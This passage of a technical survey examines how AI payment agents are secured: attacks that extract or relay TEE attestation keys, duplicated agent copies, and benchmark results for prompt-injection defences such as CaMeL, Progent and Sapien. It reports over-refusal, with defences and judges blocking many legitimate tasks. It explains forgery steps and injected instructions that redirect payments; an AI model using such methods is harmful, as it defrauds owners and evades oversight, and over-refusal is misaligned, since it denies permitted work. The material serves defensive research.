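Two attacks published in 2026 need no interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret seed used to derive their report-signing keys. An attacker with this seed could sign a report listing fully updated firmware, whatever the machine was running.

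*TDXRay* (2026) examines side channels, which are clues such as timing and memory-use patterns that remain visible from outside a TEE. The attacker controls the host's software and observes a running TDX virtual machine. The researchers notified Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, among others, because these companies rely on confidential computing to keep people's use of AI models private. Most deployments, according to the paper's summary, leave side channels out of their threat model, so application developers have to deal with the leaks themselves.

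| Attack | Processors | Equipment | Access | What the researchers obtained | False attestation reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | AMD with SEV-SNP | About $10 | One-time, to a memory module | A way around attestation | Yes, before the firmware fix |
| WireTap | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon with SGX | Under $1,000 | Physical | SGX attestation key | Yes |
| Battering RAM | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon with SGX; AMD with SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Brief, physical | Contents of protected memory | Possible on SGX |
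| TEE.fail | 4th- and 5th-generation Intel Xeon, Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Intel's attestation key; customers' signing keys on AMD | Yes, for SGX and TDX |
| Milan seed extraction | AMD EPYC Milan | None | Software | Seed of the report-signing keys | Possible |
| TDXRay | Intel with TDX | None | Control of the host's software | Clues about running programs | None reported |

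### Why encrypted memory leaks

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way current TEEs encrypt memory. The encrypted value *C* depends only on a key *K*, the memory address and the data:

*C* = E(*K*, address, data)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted value is the same both times. Suppose the invoice agent keeps a flag at a fixed address to record whether the owner has approved a payment. Only two encrypted values appear there, so someone who works out which one means "approved" can then read the flag without the key. Chuang and colleagues recovered Intel's attestation key by recognising repeated values while the processor signed a single report.

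The earlier version of SGX for personal computers changed the encryption with every write, so the same data looked different in memory each time it was written. Intel dropped this when it moved SGX to servers, where it wanted to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update (a change to the processor's internal instructions) can alter the encryption engine in existing chips.

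This weakens the argument from the Confidential Computing Summit talk that services can respond to a published flaw by requiring evidence of a patch. TEE.fail has no patch, and the machines that Chuang and colleagues attacked already had Intel's best status.

### One extracted key works everywhere

An attacker can forge the invoice agent's attestation without going near its server. They can buy a second-hand server, extract its attestation key at home and use it to sign a report that contains the agent's approved measurement, the bank's nonce and the hash of a key they keep in an ordinary file. The bank would find nothing wrong with the report because, as Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) explains, a verifier can't tell which keys attackers have extracted. The manufacturer can revoke a key once somebody reports the theft, but if the attacker is careful, nobody will know there is a theft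 to report.

An attacker with a forged attestation report still needs the owner's approval or the company's credentials to get into the company's bank account, but the forgery removes whatever protection attestation added. If a thief has stolen the agent's refresh token and the bank relies on attestation to stop anyone else from using it, a forged report gets the thief past that check.

The damage is worse where a key store releases secrets to any program with a valid attestation report, because the attacker can then get the agent's mailbox password by requesting it.

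### Relayed reports

An attacker can also misuse a genuine report without extracting any key. Sardar (2026) describes relay attacks in which an AI agent produces the genuine evidence. Suppose the company wants to send its mailbox password to the invoice agent:

1. The company opens an encrypted connection to what it thinks is the agent. The attacker's machine answers.
2. The company sends a fresh nonce, and the attacker forwards it to the real agent.
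3. The real agent's hardware signs a report that contains the nonce.
4. The attacker passes the report back. The company accepts it and sends the password to the attacker.

The nonce shows the report is new, but not which machine is at the other end of the connection. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, by the confidential computing software vendor Anjuna, compares the report to a letter whose signature shows who wrote it but not who delivered it.

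One remedy is for the agent to put the hash of its public key in the report, as in the DPoP arrangement described earlier, and authenticate the connection with the matching private key. The attacker can forward the report but can't use the private key. Sardar warns that this fails if anything other than the agent can access the private key, for example because another system supplies it while the agent is running.

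A stronger method ties the report to one particular connection. Both ends of an encrypted connection can calculate a value from the secrets they share, and the agent can include that value in the report:

report_data = SHA-256(public key ‖ nonce ‖ connection value)

A relay has two connections with different values, one between the company and the attacker and one between the attacker and the agent. The real agent's report contains the value for its own connection, but the company expects the value for the connection it opened, so it rejects the report. This check works even if the private key has leaked, as long as the agent calculates the connection value itself and never accepts one from outside.

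Better protocols can therefore solve the relay problem but not key extraction, because an attacker who has the key can forge a report containing the value the company expects.

### Five genuine copies of one agent

Attestation also doesn't show how many copies of an agent are running, since each copy can obtain a genuine report.

Suppose the invoice agent enforces its limit of €40,000 a week with a counter in its own protected memory. If someone starts five copies, each counter begins at zero, so together the copies can pay out €200,000 a week even though the hardware is working correctly in all five. A processor identifier wouldn't reveal the copies, because one server can run them all.

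Otsuka and colleagues worry that in systems where agents vote or rate one another, an operator could run hundreds of copies under one identity to inflate the result. They list detecting such copies as an open research problem.

For payments, it is simpler to keep the running total outside the agent. If the bank adds up all payments made under the owner's authority, five copies of the agent share one €40,000 limit. The bank could also accept only one agent key at a time and require the agent to renew its claim every five minutes. Extra copies could still exist, but they couldn't pay anyone. After a crash, however, a replacement agent might have to wait up to five minutes.

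### The chip makers' reply

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results. Intel says its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and doesn't prevent that person from changing data or restoring old data. It doesn't plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel extends the same position to DDR5 servers. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigation, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

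Intel points out that it stated these limits in 2021. The paper it refers to, later released publicly as *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025), does include a defence against duplicate addresses. The memory marks each block that SGX has written. If SGX later reads a block that ordinary software wrote last, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX.

Intel also recommends an integrity mode, available on 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It adds a short check value to each block of memory, so the processor can detect altered data. The mode doesn't address TEE.fail, in which the interposer only reads memory.

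The chip makers are right that they never promised to withstand an interposer, but many customers buy TEEs for the promise that they won't have to trust the machine's operator. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEEs as separating who runs a chip from who secures it and who controls the data. Chuang and colleagues found many applications built explicitly to avoid trusting the operator. A company whose provider advertises protection "from the cloud provider" could easily miss the exception for physical tampering.

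### Proving where a machine is

If the building has to provide the physical protection, the bank needs evidence of which building the agent is in. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works for a company that builds a blockchain on TEEs, compares what the large clouds offer:

- On Google Cloud, a standard TDX report carries no signature from Google. Anyone can download Google's firmware, start it on their own server and obtain a report that looks as if it came from Google. Confidential Space, Google's service for running containers, does issue tokens that Google signs.
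- Microsoft Azure signs a statement that the machine is in Azure. The hardware report underneath measures Microsoft's own software layer, which then vouches for the customer's system.
- Amazon's Nitro puts the measurement and Amazon's signature in a single document that is easy to check. But Nitro has no encrypted memory of the TDX or SEV-SNP kind, so the customer has to trust Amazon completely.

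Intel has published a more general method called Platform Ownership Endorsement. A hosting company signs the identifier of each processor it controls, and a verifier accepts reports only from processors with a signature it trusts. A factory reset gives the processor a new identifier, which invalidates forgeries made under the old one. The tools for Platform Ownership Endorsement had not yet shipped when the comparison appeared.

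*Proof of Cloud* combines the TEE's report with evidence from the server's TPM, a separate security chip that the cloud provider can vouch for. The design must show that both come from the same chassis. Otherwise an attacker could pair a TEE report from a compromised server at home with TPM evidence from an honest machine in a data centre.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that users could go further and list the individual processors they trust. If the bank's customers run their agents on 500 known servers, an attacker has to extract a key from one of them, because a key from a second-hand server not on the list won't work. This largely solves the problem of one extracted key working everywhere, but it requires trusting the operator again.

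### Three places to run the invoice agent

An agent running in a large cloud is reasonably safe from interposers. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric access control and constant surveillance, and an insider would have to install the device on the right server and recover the data without anyone noticing. Attacks through the host's software, such as TDXRay, are a greater concern. In another, BadAML, the host supplies configuration tables containing code that the virtual machine's operating system runs, and that code can read private memory.

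Governments can also compel a provider to cooperate. The comparison suggests that a secret legal order could extend to the processor makers' keys, but calls this speculative. The risk of compulsion matters more for a lawyer's agent than for one that pays paper suppliers.

Attestation is worth having in a large cloud if the bank also requires the provider's signature. Otherwise, the bank will accept a report that an attacker forges on a machine elsewhere, however well the provider guards its own servers.

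At a small hosting firm, physical access is the main weakness. A few technicians may have keys to every rack, and KU Leuven's researchers identify maintenance staff as one route for an attack. The TEE.fail extraction takes about 15 minutes, and one fraudulent payment of €4,900 would pay for the equipment several times over.

Normally a technician has to shut a server down to change its memory modules, so an unexplained restart is worth investigating. Watching for restarts doesn't help if someone installed the interposer before the company rented the machine. A signed ownership statement would show that the firm controls the server, but not how well it guards the room. For this agent, attestation still protects against network intruders, but the company should rely on the bank's limits, not attestation, for protection against the firm's own staff.

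Attestation from current Intel server processors is close to worthless on its own when the machine's owner has a motive to cheat. For example, a bank might release payment when a supplier's agent, running on the supplier's own server, confirms that goods have arrived. The supplier has unlimited time with the machine and gets paid for a false answer. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this kind of fraud against BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions. A malicious operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

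Running the agent with several independent operators helps with honesty but hurts secrecy. Suppose each of five operators has a 10% chance of cheating, independently of the others. If all five run the same task and one honest operator is enough to expose a false result, fraud goes unnoticed only when all five cheat:

0.1<sup>5</sup> = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

If all five hold the same secret, it leaks when any one of them cheats:

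1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.41, or 41%

Even the first figure is optimistic for AI agents, because their answers vary and operators can disagree when none of them has cheated. A carrier's delivery record is a better check on the supplier's confirmation.

### What would settle the dispute

New hardware could make the promise true. The processor would need to change the encryption on every write, for instance with a counter:

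*C* = E(*K*, address, counter, data)

The processor would also need to detect replay, in which an attacker puts old data back into memory. The check value in Intel's integrity mode isn't enough, because old data still matches its old check value. Researchers at the security company Fortanix have reported a potential attack of this kind to Intel. To detect replay, the processor has to know the latest counter for every block of memory and protect the counters from replay too.

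Servers lack this protection because it takes up too much memory and slows many reads. A terabyte of memory contains about 15.6 billion blocks of 64 bytes, so a simple design with an eight-byte counter for each block would use 125 gigabytes for counters alone. Better designs can pack the counters more tightly. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned encryption this strong. The alternative the researchers give is to build the memory into the processor package, which limits its size and makes it hard to upgrade.

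If a manufacturer brought such a processor to market, independent teams should get production servers, full physical access and a large reward for forging an attestation report. If no team succeeded within a year, that would be good evidence that attestation holds, but not proof, because attacks can become more affordable. The cost of reading server memory fell from about $170,000 to under $1,000 in five years.

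Until then, the useful evidence is about who physically controls the servers. An auditor independent of both the hosting firm and its customers could inspect the servers without warning, match each processor's identifier to a public list and look for interposers. The auditor would also have to publish failures. If listed servers passed these inspections for several years and nobody traced a forged report to one of them, a bank would have good reason to accept attestation from a small hosting firm as readily as from a large cloud provider.

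## How well semantic policy checks work

Published tests usually report the attack success rate first, which is the share of attacks in which the attacker got what they wanted. This rate means little by itself, because a check that refused every payment would block every attack on the invoice agent but also stop the company from paying its suppliers. Readers also need the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes, which researchers call utility, and the share of honest actions the check refuses. These two measures differ because an agent can sometimes complete a task another way after a refusal. Added time and cost also matter, since people switch off checks that are too slow or expensive.

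Most of the available figures come from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (2024). It has 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office settings, and 629 security test cases that combine those tasks with planted instructions. Nearly all the results below come from people who were building their own defences.

### Sapien's results

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien, which writes a new set of rules for each task, with two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.8 Flash). They ran the tests on AgentDojo and Toolathlon, which has 108 longer tasks and more than 600 tools. They compared Sapien with an unrestricted agent and with an agent that could use only tools chosen for the task.

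Most security tests measure how often an agent obeys planted malicious text, so their results don't separate the strength of the check from the model's own resistance. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and could fool every model judge, and asked whether the rules allowed any sequence of tool calls that achieved the attacker's goal.

| | Unrestricted agent | List of allowed tools | Sapien |
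|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks ruled out, AgentDojo (949 per model) | 0% | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Attacks ruled out, Toolathlon (212, Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Extra tasks failed, AgentDojo (of 97) | – | 0–2 | 1–5 |
| Average time per task, AgentDojo | 12–62 s | 30–62 s | 66–144 s |
| Average time per task, Toolathlon (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

Sapien did worse on Toolathlon because the attackers' goals there used tools that the task itself needed. In one case, the agent had to summarise interview feedback, and the attacker wanted a rejection changed to "strong hire". The rules have to let the agent write the summary, so they can't stop it from writing a false one. On both benchmarks, more than 80% of the attacks that got through depended on the meaning of text in this way. Some of those attacks were harmless. One AgentDojo goal, getting the agent to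 output a certain sentence, accounted for 36% of the successful attacks on that benchmark.

One of the rarer failures is more worrying for the invoice agent. The rules specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but didn't restrict the new recipient, so an attacker could have redirected the money.

Sapien disrupted little legitimate work overall, but the AgentDojo tasks it interrupted often failed. On that benchmark, it refused 54 calls in 388 task runs. The agent followed only 17 of those refusals with a permitted call, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Most of the refused calls were the payment or email that the task required, so the agent had no other way to finish. One rule looked for "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, Sapien refused 233 calls over 108 tasks, but the agent got past 84% of those refusals within one retry,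 and its success rate stayed within 4% of the unrestricted agent's.

Most of the delay comes from writing the rules, which took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task. Checking a call against a fixed rule took less than a millisecond. A company whose agent does the same job every day could avoid most of the delay by writing the rules once and reusing them.

### CaMeL and Progent on AgentDojo

CaMeL and Progent are two of the defences that other researchers test most often. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL uses two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a program for the task. The other reads emails and other untrusted data but has no tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the rules before each tool call.

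Progent does not change the agent's design. A model writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, then revises them as the agent learns more. Ordinary code determines whether each revision adds permissions, and any addition needs approval.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) report that Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, even when they approved every added permission automatically. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They excluded two AgentDojo attacks that use false information to steer the agent to a different, genuine hotel, arguing that even a person couldn't detect them. A forged invoice works in much the same way, so the 1.0% doesn't show how well Progent would handle one.

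Two later papers, *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026), tested both systems on AgentDojo alongside their own defences. *SecureClaw* used adapted versions of the original code on all 97 tasks and 629 attacks.

| Tested in | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (29.9%) |
| *SecureClaw* | Progent | 24 of 629 (3.8%) | 59 of 97 (60.8%) |
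| *Kairos* | CaMeL | 0.4% | 40.4% |
| *Kairos* | Progent | 5.4% | 82.1% |

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks while keeping task performance comparable. Both later tests support the claim about attacks but not the claim about task performance, because CaMeL completed about half as many tasks as Progent in each.

The absolute completion rates are harder to interpret because they depend heavily on the agent's model. With the defence that *Kairos* introduces, two agent models completed about 85% of tasks, while a third model completed only 32%. To tell how many of the failures a defence caused, we would also need the same agent's completion rate without it.

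CaMeL may reduce task completion less when agents use better models. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, tested it with five models on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents work together. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it separately. None succeeded against a new version that also tracks untrusted data as it passes between agents. The new version reduced the number of completed tasks, but only modestly for the strongest models.

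Results on other benchmarks are less encouraging. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control and Progent with five models, using 200 combinations of attack and task for each. Neither control clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut completed tasks by 64 to 75% on three of the four models with completion data. *INFUSE* limits these conclusions to its own adaptations of the two systems, which may have fitted its agents badly. A company's own adaptation could fit badly too, so the company should test it on its own tasks before relying on it.

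The extra computing cost is modest for payments. The added computation is usually measured in text tokens, the word fragments that language models process, which are unrelated to access tokens. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that, with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, CaMeL used 6.09 million text tokens and Progent 2.60 million. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer screen. On 17 tasks, the models' output grew from about 13,000 text tokens to 456,000, at a total cost of $5.40, or about 32 cents a task. That hardly matters for a €1,200 invoice but would matter for an agent that sorts thousands of emails.

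### Matching permissions to the task

At Cisco, El Helou, Troiani and colleagues tested how well an authorization server could limit tokens to the tools a task needs (*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, 2025). They had GPT-4o write 3,168 tasks for the tools of 12 MCP servers, split equally among tasks that needed one, two and three tools. They then mixed requests for the right tools with requests for wrong ones.

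The researchers compared two methods. In the first, a model described the ideal tool for the task, and software looked for the tool whose description was most similar. In the second, GPT-4o judged directly whether each requested tool suited the task. Precision is the share of granted requests that were appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate requests that the method granted.

| Tools needed | Method | Precision | Recall |
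|---|---|---|---|
| One | Text similarity | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| One | Model judge | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Two | Model judge | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Three | Model judge | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The model judge was clearly better for single tools, but it struggled as tasks grew. An agent usually needs every tool its task calls for, so the errors multiply. If the judge grants each of three necessary tools with probability 0.57, independently of the others, the chance that the agent gets all three is:

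0.57<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.19

On that estimate, about 81% of three-tool tasks would lack something they need. El Helou and colleagues measured a wrongful refusal rate of up to 78%.

The judge did better with clearer instructions. Its recall for three tools was 0.86 on a public dataset whose tasks often listed each action separately. But neither dataset shows how the judge handles an attacker, because the researchers picked the wrong tools at random, while an attacker would ask for the one that sounded most relevant.

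### What the semantic geometry studies tried

*Can Semantic Geometry Teach an AI Judgement?* reports four studies that tested whether comparing the meaning of an action with the meanings of a company's policies could show whether to allow the action, block it or ask a person. The studies used a language model to turn the text of each action and policy into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then compared the vectors. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

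The plan used three measurements. The distance between two vectors was supposed to find the relevant policies, the angle to show whether the action went with or against them, and the dot product to show how serious the consequences were. If software first scales both vectors to length 1, however, the three measurements carry the same information. With *c* as the cosine of the angle between vectors *u* and *r*:

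*u* · *r* = *c*

‖*u* − *r*‖<sup>2</sup> = 2(1 − *c*)

The first study restored the vectors' original lengths and found no stable improvement. The second kept the vectors unscaled. Distance was a workable measure of relevance and the angle gave some information about direction, but the dot product was misleading about consequences.

The third study combined distance and angle. This kept 96.8 to 99.8% of the policies that applied and roughly halved the number to check, but only 44.6 to 58.9% of the final decisions were correct.

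The fourth study tested finding policies separately from interpreting them. A simple comparison of words found all 2,880 instances of policies that applied. The full system then sent all 2,304 test actions to a person. It therefore allowed no harmful actions, but it should have allowed 672 of the actions and blocked 792.

Giving the system every policy changed none of its decisions, so the problem was that it failed to work out how the policies applied. The system asked a person whenever any policy it considered relevant seemed ambiguous or its confidence was below 70%. Its poor understanding of the policies probably made it ask every time, though the study did not isolate the cause. A single vector for a whole sentence may also fail to distinguish sending a password to an approved store from sending it to a stranger.

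The studies used invented policies and a simple statistical classifier, so they don't rule out better methods. The author has pending patent applications in this area and had reason to hope for a better result, which makes the negative finding more credible. The proposed next step, which nobody has tested yet, is to map who is acting, on whose authority and with what consequences.

### Five malicious actions among ten thousand

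Benchmarks contain far more attacks than a company would normally see, which hides the burden of false alarms. Suppose the agents at a large company take 10,000 honest actions and 5 malicious ones a day. A check catches all 5 malicious actions and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones:

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 false alarms

100 / (100 + 5) ≈ 95% of alarms are false

Reviewing the 105 daily alarms at two minutes each takes three and a half hours. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer under time pressure may start approving actions without properly checking them.

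| Honest actions flagged | False alarms a day | Real attacks caught | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 400 | 5 | 99% |
| 1% | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 5 | 17% |

A rate of 1% isn't especially pessimistic. Most AgentDojo tasks took Sapien's agents three or four turns, so 54 refusals in 388 runs is roughly 4 per 100 turns, though some of those refusals may have caught real mistakes by the agent. Sapien returns refusals to the agent, so nobody has to review them, but the company ends up with failed tasks instead of review work.

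### Whether fixed rules do better than model judges

*AutoDojo* (2026) found that defences that look strong against a fixed set of attacks often protect less well once attackers adapt to them. This favours fixed rules, because persuasive wording in an invoice can't override them.

Sapien's results are the best evidence for this advantage. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that every model judge was fooled, so fixed conditions alone account for the attacks that Sapien ruled out on AgentDojo. This method doesn't measure how much the judges help. They might catch many of the remaining attacks, most of which depend on meaning, but a skilled attacker might also fool them.

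Models trained to detect malicious text have performed worse. Shi and colleagues tested three on AgentDojo, and all three missed many attacks and flagged many harmless texts. *AutoDojo* reports that in a standard test with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, fewer than 10% of attacks succeeded without a filter. Adding one such filter, PIGuard, stopped every attack but cut the share of tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

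Fixed rules are also fast. Joshi and colleagues' system decides in under 10 milliseconds, although they haven't tested it against attacks. For the invoice agent, the evidence supports using fixed rules to check the account, amount and supplier, and using a model judge only to refuse or question payments that those rules allow.

### Who writes the rules

Even rules that persuasive text cannot override can be wrong. Shi and colleagues compared rules that a model wrote and updated automatically with rules that a person reviewed. Human review reduced attack success on AgentDojo to zero. The workload was light because only 6% of updates added permissions and needed approval.

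But they assumed an expert reviewer who would never allow unrestricted payments and would reject every malicious address. The owner of a small company might approve a new account number because it appears on an invoice from a familiar supplier. Careful review could achieve the zero, but most reviewers will do worse.

Even an expert may not find a single correct permission for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions for 517 Google programming interfaces. Many operations accept any one of several permissions, and Google leaves the choice to the developer. Two permissions may both be enough for a task, but each may allow something the other doesn't. The rule "give the agent the least access it needs" then doesn't settle which one to grant, so someone has to decide which extra access is less dangerous.

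Training may make models better at setting permissions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a model trained to do this for the agents it delegates to. In one case, three agents reviewed satellite images, survey data and legal documents to check a boundary change. The trained model gave each agent narrower access than the untrained model did, and the task still succeeded. This is encouraging, but one case can't show how often the trained model withholds access that an agent needs.

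### When nobody foresaw the task

*aiAuthZ* (2026) evaluates a strict list of approved payees in a small banking test with two current models. The list reduced completed tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. The standard attack had failed on both models even without a defence, so the list made the agents less useful without lowering attack success. Since one payment moved the result by 20 points, the test is far too small to show how often such a list would block legitimate payments in practice.

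*AgentDyn* (2026) tests changing, open-ended tasks, which are more like the work of a general assistant. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed about half the tasks under attack on both AgentDojo and *AgentDyn*. Most defended agents still completed more than 50% of tasks on AgentDojo, but every defence caused GPT-4o to fail many tasks on *AgentDyn*. Attacks on *AgentDyn* often had a very low success rate, mainly because the defences refused too much.

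Looser rules bring back the original risk, especially when the user leaves a lot to the agent. For example, "Deal with my bills" is a riskier request than "Pay this €1,200 invoice to the account on file." In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the action most open and 13.9% when the request was fully specified.

Strict rules can work for the invoice agent because its job is narrow. If it pays forty invoices a day and one in fifty comes from a new supplier or contains new bank details, the owner gets fewer than six requests a week and has time to phone each supplier. A general assistant may be given an unforeseen task every hour. Its owner has to choose between frequent interruptions, failed tasks and rules loose enough for an attacker to exploit.

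## Whether the three protections together close the gaps

Most people who design one of these protections expect companies to use it with the others. Kurtz and Krawiecka, for example, think verified hardware is not enough without evidence of what the agent can do. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) merges two of the protections in a system called AEGIS, which attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within the job it was authorized to do.

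Four systems that combine at least two of the protections offer some evidence. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) tests a system for agents that work across organizations. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* describes Omega, which runs agents and their rules on confidential hardware. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) puts the agent's identity and task into an extended access token. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) sets three requirements and presents A2Auth, a system built to meet them.

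| System | Use of keys | Evidence about the software | Check on actions | Missing from the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATI | Signed requests and certificates | Comparison of model, tools and prompt with approved versions | Three fixed rules | Hardware attestation, a real network |
| Omega | A user session tied to the attestation report | Hardware reports from the processor and GPU | Rules kept apart from the agent | The hardware barrier between agent and rules |
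| Agentic JWT | A separate key for each agent | A checksum, with TEE attestation optional | A registered workflow | Detailed results |
| A2Auth | Certificates and signed records | A hash of the tool list, and replay of the model's answers | A list of permitted tools | Hardware attestation, blocking of prompt injection |

The results support combining protections, because each layer stops attacks that the others miss. But none of the four tests covers key-bound credentials, hardware attestation and content checks working together.

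### Adding ATI's layers one at a time

In ATI, each organization runs its own certificate authority and exchanges public keys with its partners. An agent signs its requests and shows a certificate that ties its key to its organization. Its identity token can also list its approved model, tools and system prompt, and the receiving organization compares this list with a report of what the agent is running. Fixed rules then check every database read and write, and a signed log records those the rules allow.

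Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organizations and used two of them for the attacks. They tried 14 attacks, most of them 75 times, with five models and five wordings. The attackers included outsiders, insiders, compromised partners and people who had swapped an agent's model. The table shows the percentage of attempts stopped as each layer was added.

| Attack | No protection | Identity | Certificates | Attestation | Rules |
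|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unverifiable certificate | 53 | 56 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Replaced model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Altered system prompt | 27 | 27 | 27 | 100 | 100 |
| Repeated transaction | 15 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 75 |
| Unauthorized change at another organization | 15 | 19 | 13 | 16 | 71 |
| Prompt injection | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
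| Private data combined from two offices | 31 | 21 | 23 | 29 | 32 |
| All 14 attacks | 43 | 49 | 61 | 76 | 84 |

For three attacks, including the altered prompt, Nguyen and Husain measured only the unprotected system and the layer that stops the attack. They inferred the results in the other columns from how the checks work. On the 11 attacks they ran at every stage, the total rose from 40% to 80%. They treat swings of 10 to 25 points with no obvious cause as noise.

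The three layers stop mostly different attacks. Attestation did not stop repeated transactions, and no layer affected prompt injection. The system stopped 52% of prompt injections only because the models themselves refused them, at rates ranging from 0% on two models to 93% on another. The overall rate of 84% therefore depends on the mix of attacks. If half of all real attacks were prompt injections and the rest were spread evenly over the other 13 types, the same system would stop about 69%.

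Nguyen and Husain added the layers in a fixed order and never removed one from the complete system. Each layer mostly affected the attacks it targets, so those attacks would probably succeed again without it, but they didn't test this directly.

Everything ran in a single process, so signatures never crossed a network, and the attestation check only compared values within that process. On a real server, an intruder who controlled the machine could pass this check by reporting the approved model while running another. The five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are far behind current ones, so the refusal rates are a poor guide to today's agents. The signature and certificate results don't depend on the model.

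Legitimate tasks succeeded 91% of the time without ATI and 92% with it. However, one of the three rules lets an agent read another organization's data but never change it. A payment order changes the bank's records, so under this rule the invoice agent couldn't pay anyone. Apparently, none of the six legitimate tasks required an agent to change another organization's data.

### Omega's rules and its missing barrier

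Omega runs several agents inside one protected virtual machine. It uses the privilege levels on AMD's processors to place the agents below the software that enforces the rules. An agent has no network access of its own, so every tool call has to pass the rules. The user gets the result, a log and a report that covers the input, the user's rules and the answer. The researchers used an automated prover to show that a valid report must come from a genuine Omega machine. The proof assumes that the hardware attestation is sound, which is no longer true if an attacker has extracted an attestation key.

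The design assumes an attacker who controls all the host's software, and excludes physical and side-channel attacks. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* reports tests of five kinds of attack, with 20 prompts each and ten runs. Between 90 and 100% of attacks succeeded without the rules, and none succeeded with them.

The researchers wrote a rule for each attack before running it, so the count of zero successful attacks shows that Omega enforces its rules, but not that a company would have thought of them. In one attack, injected text told the agent to add 1,000 to any transfer, turning $125 into $1,125. The rule required the user to confirm the transfer, and the researchers counted the attack as blocked, although a real user might have clicked "allow".

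The rules also restored only part of the accuracy lost under attack. The strongest of the three models made the correct tool call 99% of the time normally, 71.2% under attack and 81% under attack with the rules on. For the weakest model, the figures were 76%, 18.3% and 27.3%.

The prototype lacked the privilege levels and measured boot, so the tests couldn't show whether a hijacked agent could tamper with the rules. Preventing such tampering is the main reason to put the rules and attestation on the same machine.

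### Agentic JWT and its self-reported checksum

In Agentic JWT, a software library inside the client computes a checksum of each agent's prompt, tools and settings. If the checksum matches the registered value, the authorization server issues a token for one step of an approved workflow. If the invoice agent's workflow were "read invoice, check supplier, pay", an agent that skipped the supplier check would not get a token to pay. Each agent signs with its own key, so two agents in the same program can't use each other's tokens.

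Goswami lists twelve threats, including token replay, prompt injection, skipped steps and a replaced library. The prototype is a set of four agents that find and patch software vulnerabilities. Goswami reports that the prototype blocked every threat request with less than two milliseconds of overhead, but leaves the full results for a later publication, so readers can't yet tell how many attacks it faced or how much legitimate work it blocked.

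TEE attestation is optional, but leaving it out creates a serious weakness. The library reports its own checksum, and the authorization server publishes the correct checksums for services to compare. An intruder who replaces the library can therefore copy the correct value and send it. The prompt check also has a gap, because the program fills blanks in the agent's prompt template with text such as an invoice, and Goswami acknowledges that legitimate text there is hard to tell from an injection.

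### Three requirements and twelve attacks

Zhou argues that a well-governed agent needs all of the following:

- Capability integrity: the agent's certificate covers its model and every tool, and any change invalidates it.
- Behavioural verifiability: someone else can confirm that the declared model produced the output.
- Interaction auditability: agents leave records of their exchanges that nobody can alter unnoticed.

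Zhou then works out which of twelve attacks remain open when one or two requirements are missing.

| Missing | Attacks left open |
|---|---|
| Capability integrity | 6 |
| Behavioural verifiability | 3 |
| Interaction auditability | 4 |
| Capability integrity and behavioural verifiability | 9 |
| Capability integrity and interaction auditability | 10 |
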